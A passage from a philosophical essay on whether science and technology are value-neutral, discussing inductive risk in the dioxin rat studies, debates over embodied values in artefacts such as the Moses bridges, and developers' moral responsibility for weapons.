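The number of rats counted as having liver tumours changed with each reading of the slides, although nobody repeated the experiment. The 1990 panel used a newer classification system that was supposed to make such judgements clearer, but its members still disagreed. They voted on the disputed slides and called it a consensus when at least four of the seven agreed. Their reading lowered the estimated risk, and Maine relaxed its regulations as a result.

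In all the readings, rats on the two higher doses of dioxin, 10 and 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, had significantly more tumours than undosed rats, while those on 1 nanogram did not. The readings differed in how dangerous dioxin appeared to be, which matters a great deal to someone setting a limit.

Douglas asked how a pathologist should classify a borderline slide. If she counts every doubtful growth as harmless, she will miss some cancers, and regulators may allow too much dioxin. If she counts them all as cancer, she will raise some false alarms, and companies may pay for unnecessary controls. She cannot choose between these policies from the slide alone, so Douglas concluded that she should consider which mistake would be worse.

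An obvious alternative is to hide the doses from the pathologists, but this could not fully work here. Douglas thought it was a good way to stop people from seeing what they want to see. If the pathologists then make the same kind of mistake equally often in every group, the mistakes should roughly cancel out in a comparison. But the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, and an experienced pathologist would recognise the signs. Most of the borderline cases were also in those groups, so the mistakes would not have cancelled out.

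Choosing a statistical method involves a similar trade-off. Toxicologists have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats must be before they count it as an effect of the dose. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. A larger experiment can reduce both, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats cost about three million dollars. With 50 rats at each dose, nobody could have detected a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, so the lack of a significant effect at the lowest dose did not show that the dose was safe. Some scientists still read the results as evidence of a safe threshold because they assumed that every poison has one, while others assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk.

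Douglas distinguished between a direct and an indirect role for values in science. Values play a direct role when they are the reason for a choice, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because it would hurt people. They play an indirect role when they help her decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Douglas allowed only the indirect role when scientists judge evidence, so a pathologist may not call a growth harmless because she wants the paper mills to stay open.

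Douglas's argument is about what pathologists ought to do. The three readings show that trained people could look at the same livers and honestly disagree, which is all she needs to claim that the evidence left them a choice. The readings don't show that any of the pathologists was thinking about regulation, or that the readings differed because of who had asked for them.

### Betz's hedged claims

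Betz thought Douglas had given the scientists too few options. Instead of declaring that a growth is or isn't cancer, they can say that they are unsure. A pathologist could report how many rats certainly had tumours and how many might have had them. A statistician could show how the result changes under stricter and looser standards. The policy makers would receive a range of possibilities and decide for themselves how cautious to be.

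This improves on Jeffrey's proposal because it does not require a probability for everything. Betz modelled it on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors. The guidance describes six states of knowledge about a quantity, such as rainfall in a region. In the poorest, scientists barely understand what determines the quantity. In the others, they know whether it will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, a range for it, the likelihood of certain outcomes or, at best, a full probability distribution. Authors should claim only as much as their knowledge allows, and if they understand very little, they should report that.

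In her later work, Douglas raised a version of Rudner's objection. A scientist who says how uncertain she is may be wrong about that too, and if she decides that this further uncertainty is too small to matter, she has made a moral judgement. Betz replied that the scientist can keep weakening her claim until it is as certain as facts everyone already relies on, such as that coal burns or plutonium is toxic. Such claims could still be false, but nobody making a practical decision needs to worry about that.

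The threshold formula helps explain why this works. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.999 falls short of the threshold only if wrongly accepting it would be more than 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. People with very different values will therefore agree to accept a nearly certain claim. Rudner's chain reaction may be an exception, because the harm from that mistake had no obvious limit.

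Hedging a claim until it is certain can make it too weak to be useful. The claim that dioxin might harm people at low doses is beyond doubt, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to set a limit. A scientist has to decide how much precision to give up for certainty, and this depends partly on what will happen if the regulator gets a vague answer. Betz recognised that value-free advice might sometimes do harm, and he called for more research into whether it does. He also admitted that scientists may lack the resources to find and report every uncertainty. The pathologists would have had to report their uncertainty about every doubtful slide, and whoever summarised their work would have had to decide which doubts to mention.

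### The recent debate

Hatchwell reports in *Individual values and inductive risk* that philosophers now widely accept Rudner's argument from inductive risk as a good reason to reject the value-free ideal. Hatchwell disagrees and offers a new defence of Jeffrey that draws on recent theories of how to represent rational belief.

Other philosophers have narrowed the argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepted that critics had rightly faulted Rudner's version, but revived his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, imagined a perfect scientist who reasons with exact probabilities. He argued that she would not be forced to make moral judgements in a way that undermines the ideal, but that she sometimes should make them. This usefully corrects Rudner, who thought that scientists had no choice.

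The most recent defence of the ideal concerns the threshold for sufficient evidence. Rudner's followers argue that evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough, so any purely scientific standard is arbitrary. In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, a preprint updated in January 2026, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) reply that everybody who thinks knowledge can rest on less than certain evidence faces this problem. They argue that social values do not solve it, because people have no exact way to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hazard. In their view, a scientific conclusion is justified by the reliability of the procedure behind it, and value-freedom is an ideal for a whole community of scientists who control one another's errors over the long run.

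Relying on later correction works best when errors do little harm in the meantime. If physicists accept a false claim about a distant galaxy, other physicists can correct it later with little harm done. But regulators relied on the Kociba study for years, and a later correction would not have helped people who had already been exposed to too much dioxin. Uygun Tunc and Tunc are right that social values do not yield an exact threshold, but we can still judge from the consequences of error that a threshold is much too high or too low.

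Another objection is that scientists are the wrong people to weigh the consequences of errors. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* claims that the motive behind that argument, wanting science to benefit society, is a reason not to want individual scientists to consider the social consequences. A pathologist is an expert on livers, not on the economics of paper mills, and a regulator who doesn't know how each pathologist weighed the consequences may weigh them again. This is a good reason for scientists to agree on standards in public and to say which ones they used. But somebody still has to choose the standards, and how good they are depends on the consequences of errors.

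### How scientists relate ethics to their work

Philosophers have mostly argued about what scientists should do, and there is less evidence about what scientists think. In the pilot study *How Do Scientists Perceive the Relationship Between Ethics and Science?*, Linville, Cairns and colleagues (2023) interviewed fifteen science faculty members at a large university in the American Midwest. Six were biologists, and the rest worked in chemistry, physics, biochemistry or geology. Twelve were men. All fifteen had joined a year-long programme on responsible research but were interviewed before it began.

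An interviewer asked each scientist what ethics meant to them and what ethical issues they faced in research, publishing and working with others. He then described three fictional cases involving problems such as suspicious data and conflicts of interest. The researchers searched the recordings for anything the scientists said they cared about or aimed for, and sorted these values into seven types. These included "epistemic" values, which concern knowledge (such as accuracy or reproducibility), and "ethical" values (such as avoiding harm or being fair).

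The scientists rarely talked about ethics mainly as a set of rules, perhaps because they didn't see it as something outside science. Of their 669 appeals to values, 281 were to epistemic values, 226 were to ethical values, and only 40 were to laws or official rules of conduct. They explicitly called epistemic values a matter of ethics 52 times, and ethical values 43 times. When asked what ethics meant, one scientist started with not falsifying data. The scientists described epistemic and ethical values as supporting each other 14 times and as conflicting 7 times.

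Linville and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the idea that scientists see ethics as external to their work. That is a reasonable reading of these fifteen people, but they had volunteered for discussions of research ethics, and the researchers warned that the counts do not measure how much anyone cares about a value. The results are also weak evidence of whether scientists reject the value-free ideal. A scientist who thinks it wrong to falsify data is insisting that evidence alone should decide the result, and Weber would have agreed with her. To test whether scientists reject the ideal, someone would have to ask them whether a pathologist should consider public health when she classifies a doubtful slide.

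An earlier survey that the same researchers cite addressed that question more directly. It found that the ideal was not clearly dominant among scientists, and that respondents tended to think science could be both objective and guided by society's values.

### Which part of the ideal survives

These scientists may have been right that objectivity and social values are compatible. The surviving part of the ideal is the rule that values are not evidence. Whether dioxin causes liver tumours in rats does not depend on the cost of regulating it, and Douglas accepts this as firmly as Betz does. To overturn the rule, a critic would have to show that moral values affect how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It would not be enough to show that scientists with different starting probabilities can draw different conclusions from the same data, because those probabilities might reflect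 different experience rather than different moral values.

The stronger claim, that scientists can establish facts without making any moral judgements, fails when other people will act on the results. Deciding how many rats to use, how to classify a doubtful growth, or whether to publish a single figure or a range is an action that can foreseeably harm others. Betz's methods reduce how much depends on these decisions, but a scientist still has to decide how far to hedge. Establishing a true claim about rats' livers is therefore not ethically neutral, even if the claim itself is, as Wolpert said of scientific knowledge in general.

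Some fields of research require more moral judgement than others. A cosmologist who wrongly accepts a theory about the early universe is unlikely to harm anyone. Hempel thought that where no particular action follows from a hypothesis, scientists should weigh their possible mistakes against the aims of science itself, which he took to be reliable, extensive and well-organised knowledge. Scientists in such fields can come very close to the value-free ideal, but toxicologists often cannot, because their mistakes can harm people.

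## Are the products of technology neutral?

An artefact might be neutral, as a true claim about rats' livers is, whatever moral judgements went into producing it. Engineers have to decide how much to spend on making a bridge safe, but the bridge itself is only steel and concrete, and perhaps moral values belong only to the people who build it and drive across it. This is the value-neutrality thesis, and its most thorough defender is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech.

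### Pitt's arguments

Pitt defended the thesis in a 2014 essay whose title borrows the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, set out his reasoning in order to reject it. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this definition, values belong to people. If a planner builds a road to keep poor families away from a beach, the prejudice is the planner's, and Pitt can condemn the planner without condemning the road.

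Pitt also argues that nobody can find a value in the material. He asks his critics to point to the value in a drawing of a bridge. They may point to the number for its height, but the drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call one of them a value and the rest measurements. He sees bricks and stones in the finished bridge, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

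Pitt's remaining argument is that an artefact involves too many people's aims for any one set of values to be its own. The president of Virginia Tech may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, the players may see it as a step towards a professional career, and others may think it has no place at a university. An F-16 fighter can kill people in a war, but an engineer may admire how it manoeuvres. Pitt thinks singling out one of these attitudes as the artefact's own would be arbitrary. He was most serious about this argument, though it supports a weaker conclusion than the thesis. If it is right, artefacts might still embody values, but so many that saying so would tell us nothing significant.

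The claim that values belong to people depends heavily on how Pitt defines values. He said that he did not want to win the argument by defining them as things that artefacts cannot have. Costa and Andrade reply that he does this when he defines values as motives, which artefacts do not have. Heyndels adds that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or safety, and not their endorsement of it. A ramp can serve fairness, and a staircase can obstruct it, without endorsing anything.

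The demand to point to the value in a technology would also rule out values that do exist. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, answers it with the example of a five-dollar bill. The bill is money only because people share a belief that it is, and no chemist could find its worth in the paper, but it is objectively worth five dollars.

Pitt's argument about too many aims is better, but it fails to distinguish what an artefact is for from what people do with it or feel about it. Costa and Andrade give the example of a chair, which someone can throw in a fight or pull out for a companion in a restaurant, but which is still for sitting on. Likewise, a stadium is for playing and watching football, whatever the president hopes to gain from it, and Miller points out that a university that did not value football would have built something different. Pitt is right that this doesn't tell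 us whether the stadium stands for prestige or ambition. Critics should therefore be cautious about reading elaborate values into a building, but that doesn't mean they can never identify any.

### Winner's two claims

The best-known case against neutrality is Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which predates Pitt's essay. Winner claimed that people can settle a political question by choosing a design, and that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, particular forms of power.

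One of his examples of the first claim is a Chicago factory where Cyrus McCormick II made harvesting machines. In the mid-1880s, McCormick spent about $500,000 on largely untested machines for moulding iron. They produced worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could operate them, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, thought that McCormick had bought them to destroy the union, which they did.

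His plainest example of the second claim is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that even a democracy has to control it through a strict, undemocratic chain of command. Friedrich Engels made a similar argument about cotton mills, railways and ships in 1872. He told anarchists that workers would still have to obey somebody after a revolution, because the steam engine would still set the pace of work. Advocates of solar power made a weaker claim, that it suits a democratic society without requiring one.

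It is often hard to tell whether a technology requires a particular social arrangement or is merely compatible with it. Winner mentioned car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible evidence that complex industries can run with less hierarchy, and he left open whether railways and refineries require hierarchical management or merely suit it. Even the bomb requires a chain of command only because people don't want it to go off without permission. The requirement is hard to escape because nearly everyone shares that aim, but it depends on the aim as well as on the bomb's properties.

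### The Moses bridges

Winner's most famous example is the parkways of Long Island, landscaped roads for recreational driving. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about two hundred low bridges over them. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses ordered low bridges to keep buses off the parkways. This would limit access to Jones Beach, a public park, for poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

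Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations Caro had with people who remembered Moses's work, and knew of no earlier source. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who recalled measuring one bridge with a yardstick and finding it eleven feet high at the kerb. Koppelman inferred the motive from the bridge's height, so his testimony adds little to Shapiro's about what Moses intended.

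He also offered a more ordinary explanation for the low bridges. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries, and he knew of only one exception at the time, near Washington. Moses therefore had no reason to pay for taller bridges. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by other roads, yet Jones Beach remained largely white, which suggests that something besides the bridges kept black families away. In a 1951 report, Moses himself said an 80-cent fare deterred low-income families.

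Neither measurement can show whether anyone meant the bridges to obstruct buses, because a clearance of nine or eleven feet at the kerb would obstruct a twelve-foot bus either way. A better test is to compare Moses's bridges with those on other parkways that banned buses. If his were much lower, the ban alone would not explain the difference, and Shapiro's story would become more credible. If they were about the same height, we would need no special motive to explain them.

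Joerges called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" who had done worse things than the bridges. Woolgar and Cooper's *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999) discussed the bridges as an urban legend. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* that they had misread him and that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. Much of his article is about how the story changed as scholars repeated it. Pitt's essay is a later example, because it puts the low bridges on the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built to relieve congestion.

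### What remains if the story is wrong

If Moses had no such plan, Winner loses his most vivid example but keeps his argument. The strong neutrality thesis says that no artefact could embody a moral value, so an imaginary bridge would refute it as well as a real one. Finding out how often designs have political consequences does require real cases, and Winner had some that do not depend on anyone having intended harm.

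In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements they could not use. Winner thought the designers had mostly neglected them rather than meant to exclude them. He also described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although they produced more tomatoes. By one estimate, the machines had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the controversy found no sign that the developers had wanted any of these effects.

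These cases show that artefacts have political effects, but the Moses story was supposed to show that an artefact can have a purpose built into it. A defender of neutrality can accept every figure about the harvester and still deny that it contains values. To answer this objection, critics have to explain what makes a value part of an artefact rather than just one of its results.

### Three accounts of embodied values

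In 2014, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offered an explanation of how an artefact can embody a value. As Miller reports their view, an embodied value must depend on the artefact's own physical properties, though it may also depend on human standards of what is good. A rare stamp is valuable, but it does not embody that value, because rarity is not a physical property. People must also have designed the artefact to serve the value, and the value must be more than a means to some value found elsewhere.

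This kind of account has to separate the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies, and the value people realise by using it. Suppose engineers build a dike to protect a town from the sea. If their design is faulty, the dike does not embody the safety they intended. A sound dike embodies safety even in years when the sea stays low, and the town realises that value when a storm comes and the dike holds.

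Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if a function serves that value, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He applies this kind of reasoning to city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. A council might reply that the bars help elderly people to stand up, which would matter on his test because it offers another justification. The test also creates a difficulty for his use of the Moses bridges. He accepts Winner's history for the sake of argument, but if the bus ban and the expense of taller bridges justify building them low, the test no longer shows that the bridges embody racism.

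Miller is more persuasive about why embodied values matter. Drawing on Rudner's argument about the consequences of error, Pitt conceded that engineers' decisions always involve values, as when they weigh safety against expense. But he thought this made it trivial to call technology value-laden, because the same is true of every human decision. Miller replies that artefacts outlast the decisions behind them. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Public attitudes towards disabled people can change much more easily than the stations can. Laws and customs can also be hard to change, so the difference is partly one of degree. And durability explains why a designer's values have lasting effects, but not why we should call those effects values.

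Heyndels argues that a purely physical description of a hammer fails to describe it as a hammer. Someone could list its mass, shape and materials without mentioning that it is for driving nails, or that a loose head makes it a bad hammer. Pitt left out function in the same way when he looked at a bridge and saw only bricks and stones. Functions can be investigated, since biologists study what hearts are for and historians study what designers intended. Once we know an artefact's function, we can judge that function morally.

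People can also give an artefact a new function. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but its use in killing helps to explain why people went on making it. Heyndels therefore allows an artefact's values to change if most people start using it for something morally different. This answers the philosopher Michael Klenk's objection that van de Poel and Kroes tied an artefact's values to its original designer. It is also a partial concession to Pitt, because the dynamite may be chemically the same before and after its values change.

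A hammer that works well is not thereby morally good. To get from its function to a moral value, we have to bring in a moral standard, which research into what the hammer is for will not supply. Heyndels also counts some unintended functions, such as that of a Hewlett-Packard camera which, in a 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. But artefacts contribute to larger systems in almost endless ways. As he admits, even a water bottle on a desk presumably contributes to the global economy. If we counted all such contributions, Pitt's problem of too many values would return. It is clearer to say that the camera had an unfair effect, and that an artefact embodies a value only when people designed it to serve that value.

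### A knife, a sea dike and a landmine

All three accounts allow that a kitchen knife is morally neutral. Van de Poel and Kroes separate its function, cutting, from the good or bad ends that people achieve by cutting. By Miller's test, the knife doesn't embody a value either, since preparing food is enough to justify a sharp edge. On Heyndels's account, we must mention cutting to say what a knife is, but a blunt knife is bad only as a knife, not morally.

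Van de Poel and Kroes chose the sea dike because its function is hard to separate from its value. It protects people from flooding, and its designers had that safety in mind. The dike also embodies safety by Miller's test, if only flood protection justifies its height and strength, and by Heyndels's, since people mostly use dikes as their builders intended. The safety belongs to the people behind the dike, as Pitt could object, but the dike still serves their safety by design. Embodying a good value doesn't make a dike good overall, since it might protect a weapons factory or cost money that would have saved more lives in a hospital.

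A landmine is a harder case because its intended value can also be safety, as with the dike, when an army lays mines to defend its own people. But a dike protects people by holding back water, while an anti-personnel mine protects them, if it does, by maiming or killing whoever steps on it. Its trigger and explosive charge exist for that purpose, so it passes Miller's test, and its usual use matches its original function, as Heyndels requires. It therefore embodies harm even while it sits in a warehouse. Someone who thinks mines are sometimes justified in defence can accept this, because a harmful means may serve a good end.

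The mine is also the example in which durability matters most. A person who stabs someone chooses to do so at the time, but a mine may kill a farmer years after a soldier laid it, when the war is over and nobody wants anyone dead. Pitt can fairly say that any blame belongs to the people who made and laid the mine. But their motives may have vanished long before it kills anyone, so present motives alone can't explain the harm.

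### Is "the artefact has a value" only an abbreviation?

Someone who accepts all this may still say that "the dike embodies safety" is shorthand for saying that engineers built the dike to keep people safe and that people rely on it for that purpose. Critics of neutrality have themselves given this reply considerable support. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that the value depends on human standards. Miller says that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, and Heyndels traces embodied values back to what people intended or culpably overlooked.

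But the longer version has to mention the artefact as well as the people. Suppose the council that installed the barred bench has lost its records, its members have changed their minds, and the people who sit there never notice the bars. A homeless person still can't lie down on it. Facts about designers and users explain this only if we add a fact about the bench's shape. The word "poisonous" is similar. Calling arsenic poisonous describes what it does to living bodies, and the word would have no use in a lifeless universe, but we still keep the arsenic itself away from children.

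If the longer version includes the physical features, it says everything the shorter one does, and the two differ only in wording. Miller disagrees. He imagines people preparing gas chambers for some extreme emergency, and argues that engineers would have to weigh the chambers' possible good uses against the bad ones if the chambers were neutral, but that nobody may build them at all if they are evil in themselves. But someone who thinks that gas chambers contain no values can still hold that nobody may prepare for mass murder, whatever the benefits. Both sides can object to the chambers' purpose, and how far that purpose makes the designer responsible is a separate question.

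### Does design change what people do?

The substantive question is whether design predictably changes what people do, and it does. A wall makes people walk round it, and bars on a bench make them sleep elsewhere. Pitt seems to deny such effects when he writes that machines "don't make you do anything". His remark has some force as a point about blame, since a person who shoots somebody has usually chosen to, but it is false as a description of the world. Artefacts also give people new options. Oxford University Press' *The Ethics of Artifacts* gives the examples of airliners, which let people travel far quickly and cheaply, and nuclear weapons, which let them kill more people than ever before.

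In *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that claiming technology is neutral lets researchers work on interesting problems without worrying about ethics. He also objects to the phrase "dual use", meaning usable for both good and harmful ends, because it suggests that we can simply choose the good ones. He notes that a mobile phone brings benefits and drawbacks together. This is a fair warning, but some artefacts, such as kitchen knives, do leave the choice to the user.

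Most of Ball's examples, however, concern the opinions of Elon Musk and of the people behind Palantir, an American company with a contract to provide a data platform for Britain's National Health Service. A government may have good reason to avoid depending on a supplier it distrusts. But a rocket flies the same way whatever its owner believes, and showing that the health platform itself is not neutral would require evidence of how its features affect patients or doctors. Ball comes closer when he quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who said that its technology would reduce the economic power of highly educated, mostly Democratic voters. That is a testable claim about effects, but Karp's statement is evidence only of what he expects to happen.

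Predictions about an artefact's effects are much safer when it physically blocks or permits something than when it is supposed to work on people's minds. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller, who carried a rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. But he also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Researchers would have to compare many similar people with and without guns to find out how guns affect behaviour in general.

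Even physical obstacles can have surprising effects, because people respond to them. Pitt suggested that bus makers might have responded to low bridges by selling lower buses. The effects of the tomato harvester were easier to predict. Nobody forced farmers to buy it, but it lowered costs and was too expensive for small farms, so it was likely to favour large ones. Its developers could have predicted this without deciding whether a harvester can have values.

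## Is developing a technology a neutral act?

Even if Pitt is right that only people have values, the people who develop technology are still open to moral judgement. Anyone who thinks development is neutral must therefore explain why the people who use an artefact deserve praise or blame but those who designed and released it never do.

### The argument from intentional action

The argument that development is not neutral has four steps:

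1. Developing a technology is intentional. Nobody designs a rifle or a vaccine by accident.
2. It changes what other people can do.
3. The developer can foresee some of the things they will do.
4. She could have designed something different, or nothing.

If all this is true, the developer has knowingly affected other people's lives when she could have done otherwise, so it makes sense to ask whether she chose well. She also had the knowledge and control that philosophers usually require for moral responsibility.

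The conclusion is only that developers have no special exemption from ethical evaluation. Teaching a class or opening a pub meets the same conditions, and meeting them doesn't make an activity wrong.

A defender of neutrality would probably question the step about foresight. Wolpert's frog biologists could honestly say they had no idea where their experiment would lead. But an engineer usually starts with a result she wants, so she foresees at least the use she is designing for. The difference between inquiry and development matters morally here because a developer nearly always knows of a use for her work and a scientist may not.

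Other uses are harder to foresee. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in the 1940s for his country's defence. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, quotes an interview in which the elderly Kalashnikov said that it upset him when people used the rifle to kill civilians. He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it "to protect the interests of my country". He did not intend those killings, so if he shares responsibility for them, it must be because he could have foreseen them or because of what a rifle is for.

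### The engineer as a mere instrument

Developers often work for an employer, and they may say that the moral decisions are the employer's. Bunge rejected this defence in *Towards a Technoethics* (1977). He noticed that engineers who act as their employers' tools refuse blame when a project does harm but accept praise when it succeeds. Unlike a tool, an engineer makes deliberate decisions, so she is responsible for them to everyone they affect, not only to her employer.

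Bunge also rejected the excuse of following orders, pointing out that Adolf Eichmann used it to defend his part in the Holocaust. An engineer ordered to do something evil can refuse, resign, sabotage the project or fight it. Bunge admitted that her superiors might punish her, and called this "part of the game of human life". That dismisses the risk too quickly, because an engineer whom a dictator threatens with prison has a much better excuse than one who could find another well-paid job within a month.

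Ordinary projects involve moral decisions too. Bunge gave the example of engineers designing an industrial plant. The managers want profits, the workers want good conditions, the neighbours want clean air, the consumers want useful and affordable products, and other engineers want an advanced design. The team can't satisfy everyone, so it has to rank their interests, and Bunge regarded any such ranking as a moral code. His own "public interest" ranking put consumers first, followed by neighbours, workers, managers and fellow engineers. If that order were fixed, a slightly cheaper product would outweigh serious pollution, which can't be right. But his main point still holds, because even a team that simply minimises costs has ranked people's interests.

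He thought that engineers should judge a goal together with its side effects. If a method M produces a goal G and a side effect S, the correct rule is "to get G and S, do M", not just "to get G, do M". If G has the value g and S has the value s, the engineer should compare g + s with the cost of M. So an engineer who knows that a dam will generate electricity and flood a village can't say that she chose only the electricity. But the sum doesn't show that the villagers lose their homes while other people get the power, so the moral question involves more than the sum.

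Jai Galliott, who works on military ethics at the University of New South Wales, takes nearly the opposite view about engineers who work for governments. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he writes that "we need people to be tools of the state". He argues that a designer may even do wrong by deciding alone to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned and requires of her. Public approval can be a good reason to do the work, and it spreads the responsibility. If refusing can be wrong, then neither refusing nor agreeing is neutral. Galliott therefore disagrees with Bunge about what engineers should do, not about whether we may judge them.

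### Does the user's free choice excuse the developer?

A better defence for developers than obedience is that somebody else freely chose to do the harm. When a man robs a bank, we normally say that he caused the robbery. We treat his car and the road he took as background, and we don't blame the people who built them. On this view, a user's free and informed choice comes between the developer and the harm, and so ends the developer's responsibility.

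This defence relies on a real difference between doing harm and enabling it. A person does harm if her act produces it without anyone else choosing to cause it, as when a factory owner poisons a river. She enables harm if she gives someone else the means and he decides to use them. Enabling is usually less serious, partly because the other person might have decided differently. A rule against ever enabling harm would forbid almost everything, including building roads and teaching people to read.

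Even so, enabling harm can be wrong. A getaway driver doesn't rob the bank himself, but he is to blame for helping the robber, who is still fully to blame for the robbery. Likewise, a developer can be to blame for enabling a harm even if the user is fully to blame for causing it.

Forge makes this point with an imaginary weapons researcher called J, who says she spends her days doing experiments and calculations and nobody gets hurt. Forge agrees that she harms no one directly, but appeals to what he calls the "means principle". On this principle, a person who knowingly equips others to do harm acts wrongly herself, except where there is a justification for the harm. J can't claim ignorance, because the purpose of a weapons laboratory is to produce things that kill people and destroy property.

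Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would also count against designing cars, since they kill people too. Forge answers by distinguishing three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of a technology is what its designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when soldiers stop an attack merely by threatening to shoot. A secondary purpose is accidental, such as using the rifle's barrel to hold a flower. Forge always holds designers responsible for the primary purpose. A terrorist who drives a lorry into a crowd is using it for a secondary purpose, and Forge does not hold its designer responsible.

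Intended function matters. A person who shoots someone with a rifle is doing something the rifle was designed to make possible, so its designer can hardly call the shooter's choice an intrusion. But function can't be the only thing that matters. Suppose attacks with lorries became common, and manufacturers could fit a cheap device that stopped most of them. Killing would still not be what lorries are for, but a manufacturer who refused to fit the device would bear some of the blame.

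A maker therefore keeps part of the responsibility when harm is the artefact's function, or when she can foresee misuse and could reasonably reduce it. She doesn't need to know which users will do harm. A company that sells a million units may know quite accurately how many customers will misuse the product without knowing which ones. Its excuse is strongest when misuse is rare, hard to predict and impossible to prevent without ruining the product, as with most kitchen knives.

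The free-choice defence also does not excuse a maker whose product injures people by accident. A carpenter who cuts off his finger did not choose the injury, even if he chose to take a risk.

### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge argues from the means principle that nobody should design weapons at all. He is concerned less with individual weapons than with designs, which don't wear out. He thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But Soviet forces later used other tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Leo Szilard promoted research on the atomic bomb because he feared the Nazis would build one. By 1945 it was clear that they had no bomb programme, but the American project continued, and its bombs killed people in Japan.

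Forge also does not accept that researchers can avoid the problem by working only on defensive weapons. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it could also help that country attack first and then shoot down any missiles fired in retaliation.

Forge thinks a weapon designer is always responsible for having provided a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in the conflict where they occurred. Paul Mauser, for example, designed a carbine in 1898 that German killing squads used more than forty years later in the Soviet Union, and Forge thinks nobody could hold Mauser responsible for those massacres. Forge does not apply this condition consistently. Later in the debate he says that Kalashnikov could not have known that people would use his rifle to suppress dissent in East Germany, but still counts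 him among those responsible.

The central step in Forge's argument is also open to question. He permits someone to provide a new means of harm only if she has good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Since a designer can't know all the future uses of her design, he concludes that she can never be justified in providing one. But this shows only that some uses may be unjust, and a weapon could have unjust uses and still prevent more harm than it caused. Forge would do better to argue that nobody can estimate the total harm a weapon will cause and prevent.

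If nobody can, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Forge puts it on the designer because he thinks causing harm without justification is wrong, while failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. Galliott thinks people with the power to prevent harm have a duty to do so. He suggests that designers could enable autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, to recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. He adds that if these designers decline the work, less reputable manufacturers may do it, which is a version of the replaceability argument.

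Forge was once less strict. In 2007 he suggested that scientists might design weapons while their country faced an immediate threat of aggression, provided that they kept the patents, licensed the designs only until the threat had passed, and made sure any remaining weapons were destroyed. He conceded that readers might call this utopian, but it would have addressed the cause of his worry, which is that designers lose control of their designs.

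### The duty to foresee

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had made this kind of worry general. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), he argued that traditional ethics judged an act by its immediate circumstances. Jonas wrote that if someone meant well, thought carefully and acted competently, nobody held him responsible for later, unintended effects. This was reasonable when people could not affect much beyond their own time and place. The effects of modern technology accumulate and change the conditions in which people act, so past experience is a poor guide to what those effects will be. Jonas concluded that knowledge had become "a prime duty" and that ignorance was no longer an excuse.

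He saw that this duty is difficult to meet because people's ability to predict effects lags behind their ability to produce them. A developer can't be obliged to know what nobody can find out, but she can be obliged to investigate more thoroughly the more harm her work could do. A toymaker may need a few weeks of testing, while a company that plans to put a new chemical into the water supply may need years. She can also be obliged to act cautiously when the investigation leaves important questions open.

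Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he gave bad prognoses precedence over good ones. This rule is sensible if the bad outcome would be irreversible and the good one merely convenient. It is less sensible if people will die without the technology, because doing nothing then has a bad prognosis too.

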